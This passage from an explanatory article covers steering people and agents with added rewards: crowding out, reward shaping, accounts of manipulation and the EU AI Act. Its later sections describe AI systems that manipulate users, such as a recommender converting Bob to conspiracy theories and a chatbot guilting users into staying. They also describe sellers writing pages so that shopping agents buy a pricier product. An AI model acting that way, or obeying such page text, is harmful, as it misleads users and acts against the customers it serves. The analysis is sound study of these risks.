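Evidence from volunteers is mixed. *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software* (Omidmand and Nosratabadi, 2026) combined 41 studies of people who contribute to free software and similar projects. Contributors who were paid or cared about money enjoyed the work slightly more, with a correlation of 0.21 across 11 samples, whereas they should have enjoyed it less if money replaced enjoyment. However, companies may hire people who already like this work, which would produce the same correlation even if pay reduced each person's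 enjoyment. To rule this out, researchers would have to follow the same people from before their first payment.

In interviews for *From motivation to governance* (2026), community health workers in Madagascar said that incentives had gradually displaced their earlier motives, even when the payments were irregular. These are self-reports, without a comparison group. A replication database also lists a finding of crowding out, from Chao (2017), *Demotivating incentives and motivation crowding out in charitable giving*, as confirmed by a different team in 2024.

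### Why a payment might weaken a motive

Deci's explanation is that people infer their motives partly from what they do. Someone paid to solve puzzles may conclude that they do it for the money, and stop when the payments end. Under a related theory, which Omidmand and Nosratabadi tested, a reward weakens motivation if people feel controlled by it and strengthens it if they see it as support or recognition. The same sum could therefore have opposite effects depending on how the principal offers it.

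Neither explanation obviously accounts for the poor results of the smallest payments, because a larger payment should give people a more convincing reason to act and feel at least as controlling. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that any mention of money changes how people understand the task. In their account, unpaid students solve the problems because they agreed to take part, while students offered money weigh it against the effort and find that 0.1 shekels doesn't justify much.

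An offer can also carry information, which Dessi and Rustichini describe as a signal from the experimenter about the purpose of the activity. A tiny payment may suggest that the task hardly matters, and an offer of any size may suggest that the principal finds the task unpleasant or doesn't trust the agent to do it unpaid. Whether a payment seems tiny depends on what it is for. In Gneezy and Rustichini's example, a professor offered an extra 200 dollars a month for accepting a smaller office might be happier with no compensation.

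These explanations apply only when people already have a motive that the payment can weaken. Hardly anyone buys shoes out of duty, so a two-dollar coupon probably has little to crowd out. The risk is greater for donating, volunteering or solving puzzles for fun. Dorner and Lancsar (2023), in *Don't pay the highly motivated too much*, predict that crowding out is more likely in people who are already highly motivated. The larger effect of conservation payments on less engaged people fits this prediction, but it could also arise because people who already conserve a lot have less room to improve.

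How closely payment depends on performance also matters. A meta-analysis covering 40 years of research, *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance* (2014), found that people's own motivation mattered less for their performance when incentives were directly tied to performance. Incentives better predicted how much people did, while their own motivation better predicted how well they did it. A principal that pays per action and counts only actions could therefore miss a decline in quality.

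### Adding crowding out to the optimisation problem

None of the MDP models of steering described above includes a loss like m. In Chen and colleagues' model, the agent's values change with experience, but the change depends on what the agent tries, regardless of whether anyone added a reward for it.

If the loss lasts only as long as the payment, it is easy to include. The price of moving the agent from action a to action a′ becomes

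Q(s, a, t) − Q(s, a′, t) + m(s, a′).

The principal can still calculate every price in advance, so the linear program for action nudges works as before. In the earlier example with two states and a budget of 1, the best plan was to offer 1 in state B every time and 3 in state A one time in three, for an expected gain of 2.33. If m is 2 in state B and 0 in state A, the agent refuses the offer in B, and the plan's expected gain falls to 0.83. A principal that knew about the loss would spend the whole budget on A and gain 1.67.

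A nudge that exactly closes the gap fails whenever m is above zero. Adding a cent to break a tie does not help if the payment also removes a dollar's worth of motivation. The principal also can't estimate m from the agent's unpaid behaviour, even with inverse reinforcement learning.

Trying different offers would reveal the full price, provided larger payments always work better than smaller ones. But the trial itself may do damage if the loss of motivation is permanent. For example, Reddi and Brunskill's landlord does well to offer the tenant 1 dollar first and raise the offer after a refusal. If the tenant had been turning down the heating on some days to save energy, the first dollar might end that habit. To plan for such effects, the principal would have to track which actions it has already paid for.

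The principal can reduce the risk by making offers only to people who would not act otherwise. In the charity example, offering 3 to the 40 reluctant students and nothing to the rest would bring in all 100, if the volunteers did not find out or did not mind. They might well mind, as the health workers in Madagascar often said that comparing their programme with better-paid ones discouraged them.

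## When does a nudge leave the steered party worse off?

A rational agent normally can't lose from an optional payment, because it can refuse the offer. A biased agent can also refuse, but it may misjudge the offer and accept one that leaves it worse off. For example, a short-sighted agent may accept a payment that seems sufficient but covers only a small part of what the agent gives up. In another situation, the same payment may lead the agent to something much better than it would otherwise have chosen.

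### Why a rational agent breaks even

Giving a rational agent the smallest bonus that works leaves its expected total reward unchanged. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove this for tree-shaped problems, from every state the agent might reach. In the route example, the bonus only offsets what the agent loses by taking the less valuable route, and the principal keeps the whole gain.

The result requires that the principal only adds rewards. In Yu and Ho's reward modification, the principal can also lower them, which uses as much of its budget as raising them by the same amount. If the shop adds a $1.50 reward for buying, the shoe customer buys and ends up with $5.50, as much as leaving was worth. If the shop instead makes leaving worth $1.50 less, for example with a series of pop-ups, the customer also buys but ends up with only $4.

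To avoid making the agent worse off, the offer must also leave the agent's original motives intact. In the charity example from the previous section, the offer of 0.60 keeps the volunteers at home, which leaves each of them 1 worse off.

### Payment for the loss the agent sees

The reward needed to nudge an agent depends on the Q-values as the agent perceives them, so it compensates a biased agent for its perceived loss, which can be very different from its true loss.

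As an illustration, suppose a fully short-sighted agent gets 2 now from action x and 1 now from action y. A payment of 1 moves it to y. One of the actions also brings 10 later, which the agent ignores:

| Action that brings 10 later | True total from x | True total from y, with the payment | Effect of the nudge on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 12 | 2 | −10 |
| y | 2 | 12 | +10 |

The payment and the budget are the same in both cases. In general, the nudge changes the agent's true total by the value the agent overlooks in the new action minus the value it overlooks in the old one.

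Bias can also reduce the reward needed for a harmful nudge. Take the gym session from earlier, which gives the agent −1 now and 4 two steps later. An agent that weighs all rewards equally would need a reward of 3 to skip it. A present-biased agent with k = 1 values the session at −1 + 4/3, or about 0.33, so a café owner could get it to skip the session by adding a reward of about 0.33. The agent would be 2.67 worse off. A principal that looks for the most gain per unit of budget may therefore end up targeting choices whose later benefits people undervalue, even if it has no wish to harm them.

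Yu and Ho's objective counts only the principal's reward, so the program treats the two cases in the table alike. The same program would help the agent if the principal's reward were the agent's true reward. This condition would fit one of Yu and Ho's intended applications, an AI assistant that helps people spend less time on social networks.

### What participants lost in the competition

The choice competition described earlier provides some data on what steering can cost people. Each reward was worth one cent. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues divided the participants by how evenly they chose between the two options:

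| Algorithm | Rewards found by participants who chose the target 40–60% of the time | Rewards found by the others |
|---|---|---|
| RaCaS, the pattern-based algorithm | 28 | 24.6 |
| All other algorithms | 30.6 | 28.6 |

The 3.4-reward gap between the more and less biased participants under RaCaS may not be entirely due to the algorithm. The organisers assigned people to algorithms at random, but each person's level of bias depended on their own choices. People who were still trying both options near the end found more of the rewards that RaCaS had left for the last trials, and trying both options also made them count as less biased. A gap of 2 rewards also appears under the other algorithms, so much of the difference may have nothing to do with how RaCaS placed its rewards.

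Comparing whole groups is more informative. Participants steered by RaCaS found about 25.4 rewards on average, while those steered by the other algorithms must have averaged between 28.6 and 30.6. RaCaS therefore seems to have reduced the number of rewards people found by about 3 to 5 compared with the competing algorithms. The organisers assigned more participants to the better-performing schedules as the competition went on, so the groups may also differ slightly in when people took part.

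Whether this counts as a loss depends on the comparison. People did no worse than if they had chosen at random, but they were trying to do better than that, and with most other algorithms they apparently could. The comparison also can't separate the loss from preferring one option from the loss caused by an algorithm that hides the other option's rewards.

### Rewards that the agent never collects

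A present-biased agent may work for a reward that it will never receive. In *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, Kleinberg and Oren (2014) call schemes that rely on this "exploitive". Their agent moves through a graph of tasks towards a goal. It counts the effort of the next task in full, but multiplies all later efforts and rewards by a factor β below 1. It does not foresee that it will change its mind.

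Albers and Kraft (2016), in *Motivating Time-Inconsistent Agents*, give an example with β = 1/3. Alice's family offers her 10 euros if she washes the car, which takes effort worth 1 euro, and then cleans her room, which takes effort worth 6. At the start, the plan is worth

(10 − 6)/3 − 1 = 1/3,

so she washes the car. But now she would have to clean the room at once, at a cost of 6, and the 10 euros are worth only 3.33 to her. She stops and gets nothing. The family never cared about the room, and it has a clean car for free. Paying for the car alone would have taken 3 euros, because Alice would have valued 3 euros at only 1 before doing the job.

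Albers and Kraft count only the rewards that the agent collects, so this scheme uses none of the family's budget. If the budget covered every reward offered, as it does in Yu and Ho's reward modification, the scheme would use 10. The scheme doesn't work with action nudges, because the agent doesn't consider them when it plans and receives each reward for the action it takes at that moment.

Finding such schemes can be difficult. Albers and Kraft prove that deciding whether some set of rewards will get the agent to the goal is NP-complete, even with a budget of zero. A simple safeguard would be to allow only rewards that the agent will collect. Kleinberg and Oren suggest studying this version of the problem, and Tang and colleagues do so in *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* (2014). This version is also NP-hard, but the restriction would protect Alice.

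A prospect that never comes true can also help people. In another of Kleinberg and Oren's examples, someone takes up the violin because they wrongly believe they will put in the work to become a concert violinist. They later settle for playing as an amateur and are glad they learned, though they might never have started without the mistake.

Taking away an option can help too. In a second example from Albers and Kraft, Alice gets 1 euro for washing the car, but the effort grows by 0.02 euros each day. She keeps planning to do it tomorrow, and on day 50 she gives up. With a deadline on day 16, she washes the car that day for an effort of 0.32 euros and is 0.68 euros better off. Without a deadline, it would take a reward of more than 3 euros to get her to wash it.

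Later work on this model still leaves the agent's welfare out of the objective. Belova, Dementiev and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent*, look for the smallest number of changes to the task graph that will make the agent complete certain tasks. In their example, a team lead wants an engineer with β = 1/2 to fully evaluate a product. The engineer would otherwise take a shortcut that needs 22 units of effort for a reward worth 36. The team lead removes the shortcut and adds a link between two other tasks. The engineer then starts on a route that should take 26 units of effort, but changes plans on the way and does 31. The evaluation gets done, but the engineer's net gain falls from 14 to 5.

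### When steering changes what the agent wants

So far, the agent has had one set of true rewards for judging the outcome, but steering can change those rewards too. In the example from Chen and colleagues above, one payment raises the agent's value for an action from 2 to 10, while its value for the alternative stays at 3. Each time the agent repeats that action, it loses 1 relative to the alternative by its old values but gains 7 by its new ones.

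*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the MDP to cover such cases by adding the person's current preferences to the state. Actions can then change both the person's circumstances and how the person judges them. For example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories, each worth −100 by his original preferences but +100 once he has become a conspiracy theorist. If the system maximises the sum of Bob's ratings, each based on his preferences at the time, it will convert him whenever it interacts with him more than twice, because the later positive ratings outweigh the first negative one.

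Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring outcomes when preferences change. These are five of them:

| Preferences used to judge the outcome | Problem |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to satisfy |
| Those the person has at the end | The person's earlier objections don't count |
| Those the person has at the start | The system may prevent people from changing their minds for good reasons |
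| Those the person would have had without the system | The system can't help people improve their preferences any further |
| A set that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to decide which set that is |

Judging by the original preferences can even make people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that follows his original wishes would encourage him to write poetry for the rest of his life.

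Making the system short-sighted isn't a reliable solution either. It removes the incentive for influence that takes time to produce rewards, as with Bob, but not the incentive for clickbait, which attracts people at once and later makes them trust the system less. Only a system that takes later effects into account would avoid clickbait because of the lost trust. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight methods either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious.

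Later authors have tried to say which changes in preference should count. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in moral preferences, which an AI system should follow, from changes it might ignore. One sign of a legitimate change is that people have considered all the information they have. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that satisfying a preference that a system has induced is not the same as helping a person flourish. On this view, the commitments that matter are informed ones that people endorse on reflection and can still revise.

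Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, turn similar ideas into constraints. They divide a person's preferences into layers of short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. At each step, they measure how strongly the layers favour different actions, and they require the total over time to stay below a limit. A coupon that appeals to a customer's short-term wants but conflicts with a plan to save money would count towards this limit. They also require that the person, looking back at the end, does not reject what happened.

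The second requirement has the same weakness as judging by final preferences, because a system could change people until they approve. Kanwal and Tran therefore also want to limit how far a system may shift someone's preferences and beliefs. Their proposal is a sketch that doesn't specify the limits, and the system would have to infer preferences it can't observe directly.

### Constraints that could protect the agent

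If the agent's true rewards are known and stable, the principal can add a minimum level of welfare to the linear program for action nudges. Let Ra(s, a) be the agent's true reward, and let V₀ be the true total that it would get on average without nudges. The constraint is

Σ [Ra(s, a) + c(s, a, t)] · φ(s, a, t) ≥ V₀, summed over all states, actions and times.

This is a weighted sum of the unknowns φ, so the program stays linear and easy to solve. In the example with x and y, the constraint rules out the nudge that leaves the agent 10 worse off and allows the one that leaves it 10 better off.

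But an agent can lose in some situations even if it is no worse off on average. If the agent is equally likely to face either situation, a principal that always nudges satisfies the constraint, because the gain in one cancels the loss in the other. Effects can also differ within real groups. The Brazilian payment reminders raised total fees for users who had overdrawn before and lowered them for others.

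A stricter rule is to pay the agent the larger of its perceived and true losses at every step. If x brings 10 later, the true loss from switching to y is 12 − 1 = 11, so the payment rises from 1 to 11. If y brings the 10, the agent has no true loss and the payment stays at 1. The agent then doesn't lose on average from any starting state, and the linear program works as before with the new prices. The principal will pay for the first switch only if its budget allows and it has no better use for the money.

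Both constraints depend on knowing the agent's bias. A principal that mistakes a short-sighted agent for a rational one will think a payment of 1 covers the whole loss. It may be easier to list actions the principal must never encourage, and set φ to zero for these unless the agent would take them anyway. A bank might pay customers to choose one savings plan over another, for example, but never to take out an overdraft. This requires no measure of welfare, but it doesn't prevent harm from actions missing from the list.

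When preferences can change, Carroll and colleagues propose a minimum for every set of preferences the person might come to have. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if, by each of these sets, it is at least as good as doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(do nothing) for every θ,

where θ stands for one set of preferences and EU_θ(π) is the total reward that policy π can be expected to bring by those preferences. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that no other passing policy beats, meaning that none is at least as good by every set and better by at least one.

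In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets the criterion, because his original self objects to any exposure. Kanwal and Tran expect this to happen often in practice and consider the criterion too conservative. Payments might make it less restrictive, since someone who values money under all of their possible preferences could be paid enough to offset a loss under one set. Steering that meets all of these constraints could still be manipulative, because manipulation may not require harm.

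### Points that reveal long-term value

The remedy described above for agents that collect rewards by going in circles can also help short-sighted agents. It is called *potential-based shaping*, because the score Φ(s) of a state is known as its potential, and it adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move. Over a run of T steps, with each reward discounted by γ per step, almost all of these terms cancel out:

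[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If every final state has a score of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This amount is the same for every policy, so the added rewards don't change which policy is best.

Bonuses that do not have this form can change the best policy. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) presents a way to convert some of these bonuses, such as rewards for exploring, into a form that leaves the best policy unchanged. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes later extensions that let the added reward depend on all the bonuses the agent has received so far, but only in tasks that end.

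To help a short-sighted agent, the designer can set each state's score to the most that the agent can still earn from there. In the illustration with x and y, and with γ = 1, the immediate rewards become:

| Action that brings 10 later | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2 + 10 − 12 = 0 | 1 + 0 − 12 = −11 |
| y | 2 + 0 − 11 = −9 | 1 + 10 − 11 = 0 |

The best action now has an immediate reward of 0 and the other has a negative one, so the agent can choose correctly without looking ahead. When the 10 arrives later, the shaping takes away 10 points, since the agent has already received credit for it. The negative amounts would be awkward with money, but not with points in an app.

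Lieder, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Prostheses for Goal Achievement*, used this approach to help people plan, with points as the added rewards. The results of four increasingly realistic experiments suggest that the points helped people make better decisions faster, procrastinate less, finish their work on time and spend less time on unimportant tasks. Lieder told Scientific American that the points give people nearby, attainable goals and signal progress. The designers were trying to help the participants, so the experiments didn't test how well the method protects people from a principal with other aims.

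The team has since worked on putting the points into a to-do list app. Standard methods soon become too slow as the number of projects and tasks grows, so *Optimal to-do list gamification* (Stojcheski, Felso and Lieder, 2020) presents one that can handle lists of realistic size. The team also wants to personalise the points with inverse reinforcement learning, according to ELLIS's project page, *Computing Optimal Incentive Structures*.

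According to the same page, the framework can guarantee that the points don't accidentally encourage counterproductive behaviour. For people who don't plan far ahead, this depends on accurate scores. By the theorem, shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but a short-sighted agent may not follow that policy. Suppose x gives a reward of 2 now and 10 later, while y gives only 1 now. The designer wrongly gives a score of 10 to the state after y and zero to all others. This raises the immediate reward for y to 11, so a short-sighted agent picks y. It loses the 10 added points at the next step and ends up with 1 instead of 12. An agent that looks ahead would still do best by choosing x. A dishonest designer could set the scores this way on purpose, without giving the agent any extra reward overall.

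## When is steering by added rewards manipulation?

People may object to manipulation even when it does them good. For example, an app that secretly times its rewards to get someone to exercise might make them healthier, but they could still resent it once they found out. A guarantee that the agent ends up no worse off doesn't settle whether a nudge is manipulative. Most philosophers look at how an influence works, though they don't agree on a definition. By most definitions, an ordinary open payment is not manipulation, but a principal can state every term of an offer truthfully and still rely on the agent to make a mistake.

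### Three accounts of manipulation

In *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026), Robert Noggle sorts most definitions of manipulation into three groups. Philosophers in all three typically distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion.

On one account, manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's reason. Taken literally, this covers little more than an imaginary subliminal advertisement that makes people buy a drink without thinking. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum therefore define manipulation as *hidden influence*, which a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. But most people would call it manipulative when a teenager nags a parent for a new phone, even though the teenager hides neither the influence nor its purpose. Counting every influence that isn't rational as manipulation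 would be too broad, because it would include dressing well for a job interview.

On the *trickery* account, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or some other faulty state of mind, such as paying too much attention to something unimportant. Shakespeare's Iago does this to Othello. Peer pressure is a counterexample, because friends who truthfully tell a teenager that they will think less of anyone who doesn't smoke are manipulating the teenager without trickery.

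Some supporters of this account require that the manipulator regard the belief or emotion as faulty, while others require that it actually be faulty. The difference matters when a linear program computes the rewards. Under the first requirement, only the people who use the program can manipulate the agent, because only they can regard the agent's beliefs or emotions as faulty.

On the *pressure* account, a manipulator attaches a penalty to refusal, but one too mild to amount to coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear that a patient's refusal to take a drug would be upsetting. The patient isn't convinced, but takes the drug to stay on good terms. This account doesn't cover Iago, who deceives Othello without threatening him with a penalty, and most of its supporters accept that manipulation has other forms. It may also include too much. A library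 that charges for late books puts pressure on its readers, but hardly anyone would call the charge manipulative.

Several philosophers have tried to combine these ideas. Joel Rudinow defined manipulation in 1978 as influencing someone through deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. On Noggle's own *mistake account* (2025), influence is manipulative only if it works by getting a person to make a mistake, either a faulty state of mind or a choice against their better judgement. Michael Klenk focuses on the manipulator's carelessness about whether the method shows the other person good reasons to act. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any exact definition is possible, and lists typical features that a case can have to varying degrees.

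### The debate about nudges

Thaler and Sunstein defend choice-architecture nudges partly by arguing that some influence is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, so it may as well choose food that is good for its customers. They also require that nudges make people better off, as judged by the people themselves. In a later passage, quoted in Koralus's *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025), Sunstein accepts that some nudges are wrong because of their aims, such as keeping a government in power. He adds that even when the aims are legitimate, officials owe citizens transparency and should avoid manipulation.

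Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch (2010), in *Debate: To Nudge or Not to Nudge*, object that leaving every option open does not fully protect people's freedom, because people also have an interest in controlling their own evaluations and choices. If an employer relies on inertia to enrol employees in a pension plan, the employees can still leave, but their enrolment reflects the employer's judgement instead of their own. Giving them information or arguments does not raise this problem.

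Some influence is unavoidable, but this doesn't answer the objection, because it doesn't justify every deliberate use of influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a passenger on a crowded subway who can't help bumping into people but isn't entitled to push a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

Koralus also doubts that nudges are as unavoidable as Sunstein believes. Researchers have found it hard to identify wordings that reliably change people's choices, and for many decisions several equivalent wordings lead to about the same result. Sometimes an organisation can avoid setting a default, for example by requiring employees to accept or reject the pension plan before they continue. But this takes up their time, and people who had to decide everything explicitly would soon run out of attention.

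For action nudges, the argument from inevitability is weaker still, because a shop has to list some product first but doesn't have to offer anyone a coupon. Thaler and Sunstein's condition that people should be better off is also hard to apply, since the shop is acting for its own benefit and an exact payment leaves a rational customer no better or worse off. But Hausman and Welch's objection is weaker against an open payment, because the customer can consider the two dollars as a reason to buy. The objection is stronger when the payment works only because the customer weighs the reasons badly.

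One reply to the objection is to require publicity. Thaler and Sunstein borrow the philosopher John Rawls's principle that a government should not adopt a policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend to its citizens. This rules out subliminal messages, even for a good cause. Luc Bovens (2009), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, distinguishes between announcing a policy and enabling people to recognise each instance of it. A shopping app might state in its terms that it sometimes chooses when to give rewards in order to influence users. The policy would then be public, but a user who received a reward still couldn't tell why it came when it did.

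Defenders of nudges also point out that people can easily refuse them. Koralus replies that employees who never look at the pension form can regain their choice only by spending time on the paperwork. A customer can refuse a coupon effortlessly by ignoring it. But easy refusal doesn't protect someone who misjudges the offer and so sees no reason to refuse.

### Ruth Grant's tests for incentives

The debate about nudges largely leaves out payments, which Ruth Grant (2012) examines in *Strings Attached*. Economists often treat an incentive as a trade, which is acceptable if both sides agree to it. Grant argues that it is also a form of power, because one party uses it to get another to do something they would not otherwise do. She therefore asks whether the purpose is legitimate, whether the response is voluntary and how the incentive affects the character of those involved.

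A bribe to a building inspector fails the test of purpose, even though the inspector understands the offer. A large payment for taking part in a risky medical trial may fail the test of voluntariness if the person is desperate for money. A payment to a child for reading may fail the test of character if the child learns that reading is worth doing only for money. This could be a problem even if the child reads more books, but a principal that counted only books would have no reason to worry about it.

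An incentive can therefore be wrong without being manipulative. The briber hides nothing from the inspector and needn't use trickery or threats. The tests of voluntariness and character also apply to incentives with a good purpose, such as paying people to conserve forests or attend school.

### Applying the accounts to four cases

The three accounts give the following results for an open payment, a hidden reward schedule, a payment that exploits present bias and a page written to sway a shopping agent:

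| Case | Hidden influence? | Trickery? | Pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shop shows a two-dollar coupon and states its terms | No | No | No |
| An app times its rewards so that one option seems better than it is | Yes | Yes | No |
| A café offers a present-biased person just enough to skip the gym | Only the reason for the amount is hidden | Disputed | Only if playing on a weakness counts |
| A seller rewrites a product page until shopping agents pick the product | Yes, for the customer | Yes, if the text misleads the agent | No |

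The open coupon also normally passes Grant's tests, since selling shoes is a legitimate purpose and the customer can refuse. It could become manipulative if the shop added a false deadline, because the deadline, rather than the payment, would mislead the customer.

The hidden schedule is a good example of trickery without a false statement. In the choice competition described earlier, a participant who concluded from experience that the target option was more rewarding would have reasoned sensibly from misleading evidence. The schedule also does badly on Grant's test of voluntariness, because people can't agree to or refuse an influence they don't know about.

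However, the experiment was not necessarily morally wrong. Participants had agreed to play a game for small sums, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that misdirection in games may not be wrong at all. This defence would not apply to a bank that used the same schedule to sell loans.

Even outside games, most philosophers do not think manipulation is always wrong. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to return, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. This may well be justified, though it would have been better to help her without manipulation. Consent can also matter, because someone who asks an app to reward violin practice at unpredictable times has chosen the influence, even if they don't know when the next reward will come.

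### Can an open offer manipulate?

The café case is the hardest of the four. Because of present bias, a person on the way to the gym accepts a free coffee that makes up for only a small part of what they lose by skipping the session. The offer is real, the person can refuse it, and the owner has said nothing false.

If manipulation is hidden influence, the owner could avoid it by explaining how the café chose the amount. On the trickery account, whether the offer is manipulation depends on whether giving too much weight to the present is a faulty state of mind, and on whether a manipulator has to cause the fault or can just make use of it. Rudinow's definition covers the offer if the owner is playing on a weakness, and Noggle's covers it if the person accepts the coffee while still believing that the gym would be better.

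A useful check is whether the agent would do what the principal wants if it weighed all rewards correctly. The free coffee fails this check, but a payment that covered the person's whole loss would pass because it doesn't depend on the bias. Rewards that correct a bias, such as one that gets a short-sighted person to go to the gym, also pass.

On its own, this check would classify too much as manipulation. A bakery sells some of its cakes to people who would be better off without them, but we would not normally call the bakery manipulative. One café owner might give every passer-by the same coffee, while another uses location data to find people on their way to the gym and calculates the smallest offer that each will accept. A customer may receive the same coffee from either owner, but only the second relies on the customer making a mistake.

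Some supporters of the trickery account hold that the manipulator's own view of the reasons matters. If they are right, only the second owner manipulates. Both owners might be manipulating under Klenk's account, since neither cares whether the coffee is a good reason to skip the gym. But then much ordinary selling would be manipulative too.

Some people might call what the second owner does exploitation rather than manipulation. The choice of word affects the remedy. If the wrong is hiding something, the owner can correct it by explaining it, but if the wrong is taking advantage of a weakness, the owner has to pay more or withdraw the offer.

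Other open offers are easier to judge because they suggest something false. In Albers and Kraft's car-washing example, if the family knows that Alice will give up before she earns the 10 euros, it is encouraging a false expectation, even though it would pay her if she finished. Similarly, players in Yu and Ho's grid game could take a bonus as a clue that a square is good, so a principal that used bonuses to lead them to poor squares would be tricking them, even though it paid the bonuses.

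An open offer can therefore be manipulative, but only if the principal also relies on the decision-maker having a false belief or, more controversially, a known weakness.

### Criteria for AI systems that steer people

In many of these cases, a computer program may choose the offer. Micah Carroll, Alan Chan, Henry Ashton and David Krueger (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, examine four criteria for deciding whether such a system manipulates people:

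| Criterion | What it asks | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Does influencing people help the system achieve its training objective? | The system may never act on the incentive |
| Intent | Does the system behave as if it were trying to influence them? | An influence may be a side effect |
| Covertness | Are people unaware of the influence or of how it works? | Some manipulation, such as nagging, is open |
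| Harm | Does the influence leave people worse off? | Some manipulation helps people, and judging harm requires a standard of welfare |

"Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems" proposes that a system is manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a person intentionally and covertly. The definition does not require harm. Because it says "as if", researchers can judge a system by its behaviour without deciding whether it has a mind.

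One way to test for this kind of intent is to remove the benefit of the influence and see whether the system changes its behaviour. If Dezfouli and colleagues had trained their program to steer people towards the other option, it would presumably have learned to place the rewards differently, so its placement of rewards depends on their effect on people. A program that sends everyone a reminder at nine in the morning, whatever the effect, would not show intent under this test.

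Of the four criteria, the incentive is the easiest to check before a system is in use, because it depends on the training objective and on how people respond. Covertness takes more work to check because researchers have to find out what people understand about the influence, and a notice may not make it open if nobody reads the notice.

The definition by Carroll, Chan, Ashton and Krueger is closest to the hidden-influence account and shares its main weakness, which is that it leaves out manipulation people can see. For example, a companion chatbot might make users feel guilty whenever they try to end a conversation. Its training could well give it an incentive to do this, and it might act as if it intended the effect. But users would see exactly what it was doing, so the definition would not count this as manipulation, although the pressure account would.

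A program that computes payments for a principal meets the incentive and intent criteria almost by design, because it selects each payment for its effect on the agent's choice. We therefore need the covertness criterion to distinguish an open coupon from a hidden payment schedule. Covertness doesn't settle the café case, where the person knows about the coffee but not how the owner chose the amount. For product pages, intent is hard to establish, and Frey and Ethayarajh could not determine it from their data on Etsy listings.

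### When the steered party is an AI system

If a seller writes a page to sway a customer's shopping agent, the customer is the clearest potential victim. Suppose the customer asks for the cheapest milk, but the agent buys a more expensive brand because of a label on the page. The customer loses money and had no chance to resist the influence, because only the agent read the page.

A customer who expressed no preference between brands may lose nothing, but the seller has still influenced a decision that the customer had left to the agent. A clear statement of the milk's fat content and price helps the agent serve the customer, even if the seller wrote it with AI agents in mind. A phrase that has nothing to do with the milk but makes the agent more likely to pick it is much closer to trickery.

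Koralus describes a wider dilemma in which people may need AI agents to cope with a growing number of decisions, but could lose control over their lives if those agents frame and make more and more of their choices. Sellers could add to this loss of control on a large scale, because a phrase that sways one customer's agent will often work on other agents that use the same model.

It is much more controversial whether the seller also wrongs the agent itself. Many philosophers think we can wrong only beings that can feel. If an AI system feels nothing, misleading it is like holding a match under a thermostat, which may harm the homeowner but not the thermostat. In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Joanna Bryson (2010) argues that people have no moral obligations to the robots they own and should avoid building robots to which they would have any.

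Others think that agency could matter even without feelings. If manipulation is wrong because it interferes with an agent's ability to respond to reasons, it could also be wrong to manipulate an AI system that sets its own goals and acts on reasons. Many current systems follow a user's instructions, such as to buy milk, and it is unclear whether that is enough. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, 2024) argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or have robust agency in the near future. It recommends that companies start to assess their systems and prepare policies, but does not claim that any system already has moral status.

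If a model has no interests, the unkept promises of money described earlier wronged nobody, but if it might have interests, developers have a reason to keep such promises or not make them. Developers may also have a practical reason to be honest, because a model that learns from its training data that such promises are false may not believe a genuine one later.

Changing a model's training rewards raises another problem, because it can alter the model's goals instead of influencing a single choice. This resembles what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls *global manipulation*, which means reprogramming most or all of an agent's mental states. The comparison fits retraining a model that already has settled goals better than it fits initial training, when there may be no earlier judgement to override.

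### The law in December 2026

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to do so. The company need not have intended the harm.

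A separate clause in Article 5 bans AI systems that distort behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It has the same requirement of significant harm. The Commission's guidelines on Article 5, which are not binding, distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion that is transparent and respects people's autonomy. They count psychological and financial harm as well as physical harm.

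On 11 November 2026 the European Commission also proposed a broader consumer law, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It would replace the 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices but keep its substance, including the rules on misleading and aggressive practices. It would also add rules on manipulative design, personalisation and other digital practices. The European Parliament and the Council still have to negotiate the text, so the 2005 directive remains in force. According to the timetable in *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), the new law should be fully binding by 2030 at the latest.

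Applied to the four cases, the two laws would probably have these effects:

| Case | AI Act, Article 5 | Proposed Digital Fairness Act |
|---|---|---|
| Open coupon | Allowed | Allowed if the terms are clear |
| Hidden reward schedule | Banned only if an AI system uses it and significant harm is likely | Probably banned if it manipulates consumers through an online interface |
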